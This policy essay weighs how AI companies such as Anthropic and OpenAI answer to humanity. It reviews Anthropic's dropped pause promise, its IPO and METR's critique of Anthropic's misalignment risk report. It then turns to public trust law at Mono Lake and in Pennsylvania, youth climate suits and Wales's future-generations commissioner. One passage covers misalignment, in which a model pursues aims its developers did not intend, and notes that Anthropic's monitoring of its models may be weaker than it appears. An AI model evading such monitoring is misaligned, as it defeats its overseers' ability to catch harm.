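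It may have been right. A trustee who discovers that a promise now harms the people he serves shouldn't stubbornly keep it. If a pause by Anthropic alone merely let a reckless rival take the lead, humanity would have no reason to want it. But every company in a race, including a reckless one, can make the same argument, and the argument gets more tempting as the company grows. By November 2026 Anthropic was worth about 375 times as much as when it made the promise, so a pause would have cost its owners far more.

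So it matters who approves a decision that benefits the fiduciary. Paul would need a court or the beneficiaries to agree, however good his reasons, while Anthropic needed only its own board's approval after consulting the trustees. Directors chosen by the trust were not a majority of that board in February, because they can have held at most three of the seven seats until Narasimhan joined in April. The trustees appear to have made no public comment, so outsiders can't tell whether they supported the change, opposed it or asked for something in return.

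On November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers said Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reported that the organizers also cited the February decision. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

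The signatures show that many people who follow AI have little trust in Anthropic, but they don't prove that the company is disloyal. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and presumably don't mind that the promise to pause is gone. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings without agreeing on what it should do instead. But the company's own prospectus gives some support to the charge about self-improving AI. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

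Anthropic has also given up some opportunities. It restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was so good at hacking, and it says it has stayed out of image and video generation to save computing power for research and safety. The restriction is better evidence of loyalty, since a company short of computing power might skip video for purely commercial reasons. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) notes that, in the letter accompanying the prospectus, the founders reserve the option to move more slowly for the sake of safety, even at a competitive disadvantage. That protects them from investors who might object to a delay, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to demand one.

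### An account with parts missing

Anthropic has explained its risks to at least one critical outsider. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR said its best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

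METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. The report's reassurance seems to depend mostly on the models' limited abilities, so it would no longer hold as the models improved.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have gotten too favorable an impression of that monitoring, whether or not Anthropic intended it.

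Some secrecy is hard to avoid. Daniel can see all of Paul's accounts because he isn't going to use them to rob the building. A report to all of humanity would also reach criminals and hostile governments, who could use a detailed description of gaps in the monitoring to evade it. Letting a trusted outsider see the full version and publish its conclusions is a reasonable compromise. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a review that embarrassed it three weeks before it sold shares.

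But unlike a court acting for Daniel, METR has no power to demand records that Anthropic would rather keep private, order better monitoring or make anyone repair the damage if the monitoring fails. Investors are in a stronger position because Anthropic must now publish financial reports every quarter, and they can sue if its prospectus misled them. Gadinis thinks investors' questions may do as much for transparency as the trust does. Investors will ask about misalignment mainly when it threatens the share price, though. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders.

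The trust could narrow the gap if the trustees told the public what changes they had asked Anthropic to make and whether it had made them. They could also press the company through the directors they elect. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, who both owe their seats to the trust. If METR is right about the monitoring, these two directors are best placed to insist that Anthropic improve it.

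## The public trust doctrine and Mono Lake

People who own no stock in OpenAI or Anthropic can't sue to enforce either company's duty to humanity, but in California anyone can sue over the state's duty to look after a lake. That duty comes from the public trust doctrine, the legal rule that the state holds certain natural resources in trust for all its people. A private trust for so many unnamed beneficiaries would probably be invalid, but American courts have enforced the public trust for more than a century.

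### A harbor that Illinois could not give away

In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted the Illinois Central Railroad more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan. The land stretched a mile out from the Chicago shore and took in nearly the whole harbor. The bill originally granted the land to the city, but legislators changed it before it passed. The railroad couldn't sell the land or block ships, and it owed the state at least 7 percent of its gross receipts from the land. But it could lease any part for as long as it liked and decide whether the harbor got new docks. In 1873 the legislature repealed the grant, and the railroad insisted it still owned the land.

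In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state by four votes to three. Justice Stephen Field wrote that Illinois's title to the lakebed was "different in character" from its title to land it meant to sell. The state held the lakebed in trust so that people could travel, trade and fish on the water. It could grant parcels for wharves, which help trade, or parcels whose loss would not substantially harm the public's use of the rest, but it could not hand over a whole harbor, because later legislatures would lose the power to protect the public. Field compared such a grant to giving away the police power, a state's power to make laws for safety and order. Illinois could therefore take the harbor back, although it might have to pay for improvements the railroad had made.

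Field admitted he could cite no case of a court striking down such a grant. He thought this was because no great city's harbor had ever passed into a private company's control. The three dissenters on the U.S. Supreme Court believed a state could grant land under water as freely as any other public land.

English courts had mostly limited the doctrine to tidal waters and the shore. American courts extended it to navigable lakes and rivers, and some later expanded the public uses it protected beyond the traditional ones of navigation, commerce and fishing. In 1971 California's highest court added preserving tidelands in their natural state for wildlife, science and scenery.

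### Sax's case for citizens' lawsuits

For about seventy years after the Chicago case, the doctrine was an obscure part of state property law. Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, revived it in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (1970). Citizens had begun to sue the agencies that were supposed to protect the public interest, and Sax wanted to give them a better legal argument.

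Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by filling in part of a bay, and two million residents would each lose $10 worth of fishing and scenery. The residents' total loss would be twice the developer's gain. But the developer will pay lawyers to attend every hearing, while no resident will give up a day's work over $10, so the agency will hear mainly from the developer. Rose (2003) explains in *Joseph Sax and the Idea of the Public Trust* that Sax had come to fear that governments were too influenced by interest groups to manage large resources whose benefits were spread so thinly.

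Joseph Sax wanted a right that belonged to the general public and that citizens could enforce against the government. *Preserving the Common Law Public Trust Doctrine* (LaGrandeur Harms, 2016) quotes him as writing that only the public trust doctrine seemed to have the necessary "breadth and substantive content."

Sax wanted legislators, not judges, to make decisions about parks. One of his main examples was a 1966 case in which five citizens persuaded Massachusetts's highest court to cancel a deal for a commercial ski resort on Mount Greylock, a public reservation. The court canceled the deal because the legislature had never clearly approved it. If legislators wanted a ski resort there, they could still vote for one openly and answer to the voters.

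### Los Angeles and the streams

Mono Lake, just east of Yosemite National Park, has no outlet, so water leaves mostly by evaporation and the salt stays behind. The lake is too salty for fish, but its brine shrimp feed vast numbers of migrating birds, and most of California's gulls nest there.

In 1940 the state gave the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power (LADWP) permits to take nearly all the water from four of the five streams that feed Mono Lake. Local people had protested that the lake would fall. State officials called this "unfortunate" but wrote that "there is apparently nothing that this office can do to prevent it," according to the California Supreme Court's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983). The officials thought they had no choice because a statute declared household use the highest use of water, although another provision let them reject applications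 that were against the public interest.

Los Angeles took about 57,000 acre-feet a year for the first three decades (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons). After the city finished a second aqueduct in 1970, it took almost 100,000. The Mono Lake Committee (2026), a local conservation group, records that by 1982 the lake had fallen 45 feet and lost half its volume. In 1979 coyotes crossed newly exposed land to Negit Island, once the gulls' favorite nesting site. Two years later, 95 percent of the lake's gull chicks died before maturity. LADWP suggested other causes, such as hot weather and human activity. But it also forecast that the lake would drop another 43 feet over 80 to 100 years before it stabilized.

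Tim Such, a Berkeley student who had been reading Sax, was the first to suggest using the public trust doctrine in court, according to the Mono Basin Clearinghouse's *The Public Trust Doctrine at Mono Lake*. The National Audubon Society, the Mono Lake Committee, Friends of the Earth and four local landowners sued in 1979.

Mono Lake is an awkward example of the problem that worried Sax, because the water supplied roughly three million people, who were as much a part of the public as the birdwatchers were. A duty to serve the people of California did not by itself settle which of them should have the water.

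### The 1983 ruling

LADWP argued that the plaintiffs had no standing. In decisions from 1904 and 1922, California courts had let only the state or the United States sue to stop diversions that threatened navigation. The California Supreme Court replied that any member of the general public could now sue over harm to the trust. The families who lost their reading lessons in the earlier example had no such right against the charity's directors. The public's right to sue mattered at Mono Lake because the state itself had issued the permits, so an attorney general who sued would have been attacking the state's own decision.

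In the Mono Lake case, California's attorney general argued that every public purpose should count as a purpose of the trust. The court rejected this because the state could then do anything it liked with trust property and call it a public use. An AI company's duty to "benefit humanity" has the same weakness, since the company can describe almost any product as a benefit.

LADWP claimed that its permits gave it a permanent right to the water, whatever happened to the lake. The plaintiffs' position implied that most of California's water users were breaking the law. The court rejected both views. It held that the state may let a city take water even if this harms a lake, since much of California would otherwise be uninhabitable. But the state must consider the harm first and protect the public's uses of the water "whenever feasible." It must also keep supervising the diversion, and it may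 revise its decision even if it made the original one carefully.

This continuing power goes beyond Paul's. If Paul signs a valid lease with an honest tenant, he can't cancel it ten years later because it turned out badly for Daniel. Los Angeles had relied on its permits for four decades. The court told the state to take that reliance into account, but did not let the city use it to prevent a review, which would be the first time anyone had weighed the city's needs against the lake's.

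The court did not order any water returned to the lake, writing, "We do not dictate any particular allocation." It enforced something closer to a duty of care than a duty of loyalty, because the state had to inform itself and reconsider the allocation but remained free to favor Los Angeles.

### What happened to the lake

A court did not halt the diversions until 1989, ten years after the plaintiffs sued, according to a timeline from the State Water Board, which issues California's water permits. By then another law was helping the effort to save the lake. *Mono Basin EIR Appendix R. Legal History* (1993) explains that a state appeals court ruled in 1989 that a fish-protection statute applied to the city's licenses. The statute made water licenses issued in the area after September 1953 conditional on leaving enough water for fish, but the board issued the city's licenses in 1974 without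 enforcing that condition. The legislature also created a fund that, in Heydinger's view, tipped the balance toward saving the lake.

After 43 days of hearings, the board decided how much water the lake should have. Its *Mono Lake Basin Water Right Decision 1631* (1994) banned exports until the lake reached 6,377 feet above sea level, then limited them so that it would rise to 6,391 feet in about twenty years. The long-term target was 6,392 feet, 25 feet below the 1941 level. The vote was unanimous and no party appealed, according to the Mono Lake Committee's *The Mono Lake Decision turns 30*.

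| Date | Event | Lake level in feet |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Los Angeles begins to divert the streams | 6,417 |
| 1979 | Conservation groups sue | 6,373 |
| 1982 | The lake reaches its lowest level | 6,372 |
| 1994 | The board sets limits | 6,375 |
| 2014 | The board had expected the lake to reach its target | 6,392 (target) |
| June 1, 2026 | Measured level | 6,382.9 |

The duty has achieved a good deal. The lake is more than 50 feet above the level where LADWP once expected it to settle. LADWP has cut its deliveries from the area by 85 percent since 1994 and spent nearly $50 million improving conditions there, according to Sierra Wave's *LADWP Announces Annual Mono Lake Level Reading* (2026). But in 32 years the lake has risen less than half of the 17 feet it needed.

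Part of the trouble is how the State Water Board wrote its export limits, which its *Mono Lake Basin* page lists. While the lake is recovering, Los Angeles may export 16,000 acre-feet a year whenever the level is between 6,380 and 6,391 feet. Once the lake has reached 6,391 feet, stricter rules apply, including a ban on all exports below 6,388 feet. Los Angeles can therefore export water at today's level only because the lake has never reached 6,391 feet.

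The board foresaw that the plan might fail. A clause in the city's licenses, which LADWP (2026) quoted in a letter to the board, provides for a hearing if the lake had not reached 6,391 feet by September 28, 2020. The lake fell far short, and the board still hasn't held the hearing. In March 2026 the board directed its staff to prepare for one, according to a State Water Board (2026) notice. The Mono Lake Committee reported in *State Water Board's March 17, 2026 meeting on Mono Lake makes headlines* (2026) that board members agreed to hold it within the year. Staff ran workshops in June, but the board's page listed no hearing date as of early December.

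Los Angeles plans to take its full 16,000 acre-feet this year, equivalent to a third of a foot of lake level according to the Mono Lake Committee's *2026–2027 Mono Lake level forecast report* (2026). The committee expects the lake to be about half a foot lower in April 2027 than it was a year earlier. The California Policy Center's *The Economics of Managing Mono Lake* (2026) argues that the acute crisis is over and reports that LADWP's model has the lake reaching its target in 22 to 26 years. Even on that estimate, the lake would be at least 34 years late. A model the board commissioned from UCLA suggests the lake probably won't reach the target at all under the present limits.

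LADWP and the Mono Lake Committee measured the lake together on April 1 and agreed on a level of 6,382.75 feet, so both sides know how far behind they are (LADWP, 2026). OpenAI's promised report on "progress toward its mission" has no comparable measure, so even if it came out on time, people could still argue over whether there had been any progress.

### Pennsylvania's constitutional trust

California's judges had developed their version of the public trust case by case, while Pennsylvania's voters added one to their constitution in 1971. Under Article I, Section 27, Pennsylvania's public natural resources belong to all the people, "including generations yet to come," and the state must conserve them as trustee.

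The clause had little effect for four decades. In 2012 the legislature required towns to allow gas operations in every zoning district, including residential ones. In *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013), the state's supreme court struck down that requirement. Three of the six justices relied on the trust, and a fourth reached the same result for other reasons, so the trust reasoning did not yet bind later courts.

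It became binding in 2017, when the court decided a lawsuit brought by the Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation, an advocacy group. Pennsylvania had leased state forests to gas drillers, and the legislature had moved hundreds of millions of dollars of the proceeds into general spending. The court held that the forests and the gas beneath them were trust property, and that the state had to manage them with a private trustee's prudence, loyalty and impartiality. Because the royalties were payment for trust property, the state had to spend them on conserving the environment. Paul would commit the same breach if he sold one of the six apartments and added the money to Daniel's monthly checks.

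In 2021 the court applied the same reasoning to the bonuses and rents that drillers pay for their leases. A lower court had treated a third of this money as income that the state could spend freely, much as Paul pays the rent to Daniel. The supreme court disagreed because the constitution gives living and future Pennsylvanians the same interest at the same time, whereas Daniel has a right to the income during his life and his children get the building afterward. The living therefore have no separate claim to the income.

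This is unusually strong protection for people who don't exist yet. It also avoids the problem of Rosa, who owed her existence to Paul's neglect, because a court can compare what is in the fund with what should be there without knowing who the future Pennsylvanians will be. But the trust didn't require the state to leave the gas in the ground, and replacing a forest's value in the fund's accounts is much easier than regrowing the forest.

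### The case against the doctrine

Richard Lazarus, who had represented the federal government in the Mono Lake case, argued in 1986 that the doctrine had become an unnecessary fiction. By then, legislatures had passed modern environmental statutes under their ordinary power to regulate. He thought talk of ancient property rights obscured the better reasons for those laws, and he doubted that judges would always be as friendly to the environment as Sax hoped.

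Mono Lake gives him some support. The fish statute set a firmer requirement than "whenever feasible," which Heydinger thought had left courts and agencies unable to balance the interests at stake. Federal air-quality standards also mattered to the board in 1994, because dust was blowing off the exposed lakebed. But the board issued the city's licenses without enforcing the fish statute, which was then more than twenty years old, so even a good statute needs someone who can sue when an agency ignores it.

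In *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public*, James Huffman objects on grounds of democracy and property. He says the doctrine appeals to environmentalists as a way around "political compromise and vested property rights." He sees no good reason for a judge to reopen a legislative bargain that a city has spent decades building on, in the name of public rights that earlier courts had never recognized. He adds that most courts ignored Sax's plea to extend the doctrine.

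The objection is weaker against the leading cases than against some of the doctrine's more ambitious uses. In the Chicago case, the Supreme Court upheld elected legislators' decision to undo a bargain their predecessors had struck. In the Mono Lake case, the court sent the question back to a state agency. Pennsylvania's judges did overrule their legislature, but they were applying a text that voters had approved.

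The doctrine's legal basis is harder to defend. The Supreme Court has since treated it as a matter of state law, which leaves it unclear why a state legislature couldn't abolish it. Idaho's legislature narrowed it by statute in 1996 and exempted water rights. Wood and Levitt (2015), in *The Public Trust Doctrine in Environmental Decision Making*, describe the trust as an attribute of sovereignty with constitutional force, which would put it beyond a legislature's reach. That view is close to the wider claim that all government is a trust, and courts have been slow to accept it. Manahan (2019), in *The Constitutional Public Trust Doctrine*, argues more modestly that many state constitutions, read carefully, already contain such a trust. Ryan (2025) finds that trust claims have done especially well in states whose constitutions mention the trust or environmental rights. Young people suing over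 climate change, in cases such as *Juliana v. United States* and *Held v. Montana*, have had to work within these limits.

### Which parts of AI the doctrine might reach

The fear behind the Chicago case was that one company would control something a whole city's trade depended on. *The Public Trust as an Antimonopoly Doctrine* (Blumm and Moses, 2017) treats opposition to monopoly as central to the doctrine. Someone who worries that a few AI companies will control what everyone else needs might therefore want those companies' models put in public trust.

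No one seems to have developed a legal proposal to apply the doctrine to AI, and one would probably fail under the existing cases. Illinois owned the lakebed before the railroad did. When California's courts enforced the trust against people who had bought tidelands, they refused to award compensation because the buyers had never received full title. But no state has ever owned OpenAI's models or the chips that run them. If California declared that it held them in trust, it would probably be taking private property and would have to pay for it, at prices no state could afford.

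Some of the data that goes into AI is closer to a lakebed. In "The Public Trust in Data" (2021), the legal scholar Aziz Huq proposed that states and cities hold their residents' personal and location data in public trust. They could then let companies use the data, but only in ways that benefited the public broadly. AI companies would be obvious customers. Unlike water, data isn't used up when a company uses it, so the main danger is an exclusive deal. If a state gave one AI company sole access to its hospital records for fifty years, the reasoning of the Chicago case would allow a later legislature to cancel the contract, although no court has applied the doctrine to data in this way.

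Radio spectrum is another public resource, and federal law treats its private users a little like trustees. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court said the government could require a broadcaster to act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for its community. Broadcasters hold temporary licenses to use frequencies they don't own, so the government can attach conditions. Similarly, since 1980 the government has been able to force owners of inventions made with federal research money to license them to others in some circumstances, but it did not use that power in the first forty years. Members of the public have no right to make the government use it, and Sax wanted citizens' lawsuits to fill that gap.

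The doctrine already applies to some of the water that AI uses. Earthjustice's *A Water-Hungry Data Center Could Threaten Utah's Great Salt Lake* (2026) warns that a proposed data center could worsen the decline of the lake, which is drying up as Mono Lake was. A public trust claim there might protect the lake and the people who breathe its dust, but it would not affect how a company trained or released the models running in the data center.

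A legislature could go further by statute. *Entrusting Groundwater* (Lyness, 2023) discusses a Michigan bill that would declare groundwater to be held in public trust and require state agencies to check whether their rules protect it. A similar law could cover a state's health records, research data and publicly owned computers, and could let any resident sue over a careless contract. This would be new policy modeled on the doctrine, so its supporters would have to get it passed.

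The rule about old permits, which doesn't depend on who owns the models, may be the most useful one to borrow. If a government began to license powerful AI systems, the law could state that no license gives a company a permanent right to cause harm, and that the regulator must reconsider each license as evidence accumulates. The Mono Lake case suggests that such a law should also set a date for the review and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. A six-year wait for a promised hearing was tolerable at Mono Lake, but an AI company might release several generations of models in that time.

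Even a well-drafted law of this kind would cover only part of humanity. Illinois held its harbor in trust for the people of Illinois, and Pennsylvania holds its public natural resources for present and future Pennsylvanians. A California trust over AI would owe nothing to people in Kenya, even if Californian companies had trained their models on Kenyans' data.

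## Lawsuits and a public office for future generations

Unlike people in Kenya, who could at least complain about an AI company in California, people who will be born in 2080 need someone alive today to complain for them. Groups of young people in the Philippines and the United States have tried to speak for future generations by suing their governments, and Wales has given the job to a public official. The three best-known lawsuits ended very differently.

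| | Oposa v. Factoran (Philippines) | Juliana v. United States | Held v. Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke for future people | 43 children | 21 young people, with a climate scientist as guardian for future generations | 16 young people, suing for themselves |
| Whether the court let them sue | Yes | No | Yes |
| What duty the court found | To protect the people's right to a healthy ecology | None | To maintain a healthy environment, including a stable climate |
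| What the court ordered | A trial, which never took place | Dismissal | An end to two limits on climate reviews |

### The children and the logging licenses

In 1989, 92 companies held government licenses to log 3.9 million hectares of the Philippines, although only about 800,000 hectares of old-growth forest remained. In March 1990 Antonio Oposa, a lawyer, sued the environment secretary, Fulgencio Factoran, to get all the licenses canceled. He sued on behalf of "generations yet unborn" and 43 children from every region of the country.

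Oposa (1994), in *In Defense of Future Generations*, explained that he sued the government rather than 92 companies because one lawyer fighting them all would be like "an ant trying to quarrel with an elephant." He asked for no money, to keep the case simple. His main legal theory was that the forests were trust property, with the present generation as trustee and future generations as beneficiaries. He imagined a man who agrees to look after land until his friend's baby son grows up. The man may sell the fruit in the meantime, but instead he sells the land and buys himself a car.

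The trial court dismissed the case without hearing any evidence. It ruled that the children had no clear right to enforce, that logging was a political question, and that canceling the licenses would break the government's contracts. In July 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court disagreed on every point. It held that the children could sue for themselves and for later generations, because each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next. It also held that a logging license was not a contract and that the government could withdraw it in the public interest, much as California could revise Los Angeles's water permits. But the court did not cancel any licenses. It sent the case back for a trial where the companies could defend their licenses, and that trial never happened.

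Most of the licenses disappeared anyway. Oposa reported that only about 27 were left by 1994. Figures from the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, a government research body, show 19 in 2000 and two by 2014, covering about 120,000 hectares (PIDS 2018). The ruling can't explain much of the early decline, because Factoran's department had already banned logging in old-growth forests from 1992, and Congress passed a law that year to protect them. In 2011 the president suspended logging in natural forests across the country. Oposa credited sympathetic officials, who he thought may have used the pressure from his lawsuit as an excuse to be stricter.

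Factoran, one of those officials, recalled in *A Reaction to the Right to a Balanced and Healthful Ecology* that he had welcomed the suit and told his lawyers to drop all technical objections. He wanted the government to put its reasons for allowing logging on record, so that later generations would know why they had inherited forests in such a poor state. The record would have been a trustee's account to beneficiaries who did not yet exist. But the government's lawyers were afraid of setting a bad precedent and fought the case on procedure.

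Factoran still thought courts were the wrong place to decide whether to allow logging. His department once confiscated illegally cut logs worth millions of pesos, but a judge twice ordered it to leave them alone, which gave the logger time to remove them. Factoran preferred to cancel concessions when organized local communities asked him to and could help guard the forest.

Dante Gatmaytan, a law professor at the University of the Philippines, argues in *The end of cute* (2015) that the court would have reached the same decision if the children had relied only on their own rights and not mentioned the unborn. Court rules issued in 2010 let any Filipino citizen sue on behalf of future generations, but such a citizen can also sue for herself. Gatmaytan had earlier called the Oposa ruling an aberration in *Artificial Judicial Environmental Activism*, because the same court's other decisions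 often showed little concern for the environment.

He concedes that the unborn would make a difference if their interests changed what the plaintiffs asked for. Their interests made no such change in the Philippine case, since a living ten-year-old and her great-grandchildren would both benefit from saving the forest. But suppose a government buried nuclear waste in containers that would last 120 years. Every child alive today would be safe, so a lawyer who represented only living children would have no reason to object, while a lawyer for people born in 2150 would demand better containers.

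### Two obstacles in federal court

In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government in Oregon. They argued that it had promoted fossil fuels for decades despite knowing the danger, violating their constitutional rights and its duty as trustee of the environment. James Hansen, a climate scientist, joined them as guardian for future generations. They asked the court to order the government to plan a phase-out of fossil-fuel emissions.

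To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff must have an injury that is concrete, affects her in particular and has happened or is about to. The defendant must have helped cause it. A court order must also be likely to remedy the injury, at least in part, a requirement lawyers call redressability.

If a factory poisons a town's water, each resident who falls ill can sue over her own illness, even if thousands of others have the same one. But if she complains only that the government is breaking the law, her complaint is no different from anyone else's, and federal judges will tell her to take it to Congress or the voters. A harm shared by everyone is hard to bring to court because it tends to look like this second kind of complaint. The larger and more evenly spread a danger is, the harder it is for any one person to show how it harms her in particular.

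The rule exists for a good reason. If anyone could sue over any bad policy, unelected judges would end up making most of the policy. A harm to everyone also harms a majority of voters, who can elect someone else. But the unborn and foreigners have no vote, so this defense works badly for two groups to whom a duty to humanity would matter most.

The young plaintiffs in Juliana did show particular injuries. One had left her home on the Navajo reservation because of a water shortage, and another had repeatedly fled a flooded house. The Ninth Circuit accepted these injuries in January 2020. Since one plaintiff with standing is enough, it did not need to decide whether Hansen could speak for the unborn.

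They lost on redressability, by two votes to one. The majority thought that a plan to phase out fossil fuels would require judges to supervise many policy decisions for decades, and that those decisions belonged to Congress and the president. The dissenting judge, Josephine Staton, thought a court could at least slow the damage. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the only defenses against an approaching asteroid.

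The plaintiffs then gave up the plan and asked only for a declaration that the government's energy policy violated their rights, as the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Juliana v. United States* recounts. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered the trial judge to dismiss the case anyway. The revised suit had not fixed the problem with standing, according to the ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends with Supreme Court's cert*. The court lacked the power to issue an order strong enough to help the plaintiffs, and a declaration alone was too weak to count as a remedy.

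The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court whether they had to show in detail how officials would respond to a declaration. The Court declined to hear the case on March 24, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Juliana v. United States*). The Justice Department (2025) complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had "tied up the United States in litigation" for nearly a decade. No court had held a trial on the evidence in that time. Kelsey Juliana, for whom the case is named, was by then a 29-year-old teacher.

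A lawsuit may fail even if it challenges only a few policies. In October 2025 a federal judge in Montana dismissed a suit by young people against three of President Trump's executive orders on energy, because enforcing a ruling in their favor would have required the court to oversee a great many agency decisions.

### What the Montana plaintiffs won

Montana's own courts were more receptive. The state's constitution gives everyone a right to "a clean and healthful environment" and requires the state to maintain one "for present and future generations." In March 2020, 16 young people aged 2 to 18 sued the state. They mainly challenged a 2011 law that had led state agencies to stop considering greenhouse gases when reviewing proposed mines, power plants and other projects.

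The legislature changed the law several times in the months before the trial. It repealed a policy of promoting fossil fuels, which ended one of the plaintiffs' claims. It also made the ban on considering greenhouse gases explicit and provided that a missing or inadequate climate review could almost never delay or cancel a permit. The state asked for psychiatric examinations of eight of the plaintiffs, but the trial judge, Kathy Seeley, refused.

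At the seven-day trial in June 2023, the plaintiffs showed that Montana was warming faster than the world as a whole. If emissions continued as usual, Montana would be almost ten degrees Fahrenheit hotter in 2100 than in 2000. By 2050 it would have 11 to 30 more days a year above 90 degrees. The plaintiffs also described their own losses, such as summers indoors because of wildfire smoke and family ranches short of water. Seeley ruled for them in August. On appeal, the state argued that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, but it did not dispute her findings about the climate.

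Montana's Supreme Court upheld her decision by six votes to one in December 2024. In *Held v. State of Montana* (2024), Chief Justice Mike McGrath reasoned that the constitution gives the right to "all persons," so any Montanan could challenge a violation of it, even if many others had the same complaint. Otherwise, he wrote, quoting an earlier case, "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody."

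The state also argued that no ruling in Montana could do much about the world's climate. McGrath accepted that this might be true, but he compared the argument to jumping off a bridge because everyone else was doing it. He reasoned that the court had to remedy an injury to the plaintiffs' constitutional rights. The state had caused that injury by "blindfolding" itself and the public before approving projects, and a court could put a stop to that.

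The dissenting justice thought the plaintiffs' injury was too abstract, because they had not challenged a permit for any actual project and had suffered no more than the rest of the public. He was right that the ruling alone would make little practical difference. According to the Montana Supreme Court's *Synopsis of the Case* (2024), the court stopped the state from enforcing the ban but left open whether any particular project needed a climate review. The plaintiffs had originally asked for much more, including a full account of Montana's emissions, a plan to reduce them and an expert to review the plan for the court. Seeley had dismissed those requests long before the trial, and nobody appealed the dismissal.

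The legislature responded in 2025 by requiring the state to assess emissions from fossil-fuel projects, but stressed that environmental reviews only provide information and do not allow an agency to refuse a permit. Shanahan, Dillon and Poteat report in *Montana*, a guide to the state's environmental law, that agencies were still waiting for formal guidance. A coal company might therefore get the same permit as before, even if the review gives a more complete estimate of the damage.

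### A commissioner for people not yet born

Wales took another approach with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The act originally applied to 44 public bodies, including the Welsh government, local councils and health boards. They must try to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. Each must also publish objectives that contribute to seven national goals, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. The goals include a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a "globally responsible Wales," so councils are supposed to consider people outside Wales too.

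The act created a commissioner to serve as a guardian for future generations. The commissioner can review whether a public body is taking proper account of the long term and recommend changes. The body must publish a response. It must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or prefers another way of achieving the same aim. The commissioner can't cancel a decision or fine anyone. The Auditor General for Wales must also examine each body's performance at least once every five years.

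Courts have given the duties little extra force. In 2019 a judge refused to let opponents of a school closure rely on the act, because she thought its language was too general and aspirational for a court to enforce. Future generations therefore depend heavily on the commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years and whose office they fund. Those ministers also run the most important body that the commissioner reviews, which gives reason to doubt the commissioner's independence.

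The office's best-known dispute was with the Welsh government, which wanted to build about 14 miles of motorway to relieve congestion on the M4 near Newport. The road would have cost well over £1 billion and crossed the Gwent Levels, a wetland rich in wildlife. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, objected at the public inquiry that the plan did not meet the needs of future generations. The government, through its lawyers, replied that the act let it weigh the road's economic benefits against the environmental damage. The inspector who ran the inquiry recommended building the road.

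Mark Drakeford, the first minister, rejected the motorway in June 2019. He said the government could not afford it, and that he would have refused it even with the money because he gave the damage to the Levels more weight than the inspector had. Supporters of the act often call this decision its greatest success. Howe's objection probably made the road harder to approve, but Drakeford had plenty of other reasons to refuse it, and both sides had argued that the act supported their case. A different first minister, with the same act and advice, could easily have approved the motorway.

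Evaluations of the act as a whole have been mixed. The Auditor General reported in 2020 that public bodies could point to real changes in how they worked, but still had to apply the act's principles more consistently. In 2021, a committee of the Welsh parliament found that short-term and late funding made it hard for public bodies to plan ahead. In 2025, the Auditor General concluded that the act had made a difference but had not produced the system-wide change it was meant to bring. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the commissioner, because nobody knows what Welsh councils would have done without one.

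### Advice against compulsion

A commissioner has some advantages over a litigant. Howe did not need to show that the motorway had injured her, or wait until it had injured somebody else. She could also examine matters that no plaintiff would take to court, such as how public bodies choose their suppliers. The young Americans in Juliana, by contrast, spent almost ten years trying unsuccessfully to get a trial.

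But a commissioner needs the government to listen. Montana's government fought the plaintiffs for almost five years and rewrote the law on the eve of the trial, but it still had to obey the court. If Drakeford had wanted the road, he could have ignored a critical report from Howe and published his reasons. Advice is most useful to a government that already half agrees, so a commissioner helps people who don't exist yet less when the government disagrees, which is when they most need a representative.

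Giving the office more power may provoke legislators into abolishing it, and future generations cannot protest. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand information and time to comment on bills, which in practice let him delay them. Some legislators resented this. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and it later abolished the post.

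A sensible compromise would let a commissioner go to court only over failures that are easy to prove, such as a refusal to hand over records or answer a recommendation. The judge would not have to decide how much a motorway matters to people in 2100, but the commissioner could at least make sure that the government had considered those people and explained itself. This is roughly what the plaintiffs won in Montana and what Factoran had wanted to do voluntarily.

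### What a case about AI would need

A lawsuit on behalf of future people would need a specific law or government decision to challenge. The Montana plaintiffs challenged a law that prevented agencies from considering greenhouse gases. The closest equivalent for AI would be a law that prevented regulators from considering catastrophic risks, or a government's decision to license a particular model. If a company can release a model without permission, there may be no government decision to challenge, and constitutional duties like Montana's mostly apply to governments. A commissioner would have more freedom, because she could investigate a government's failure to regulate AI at all.

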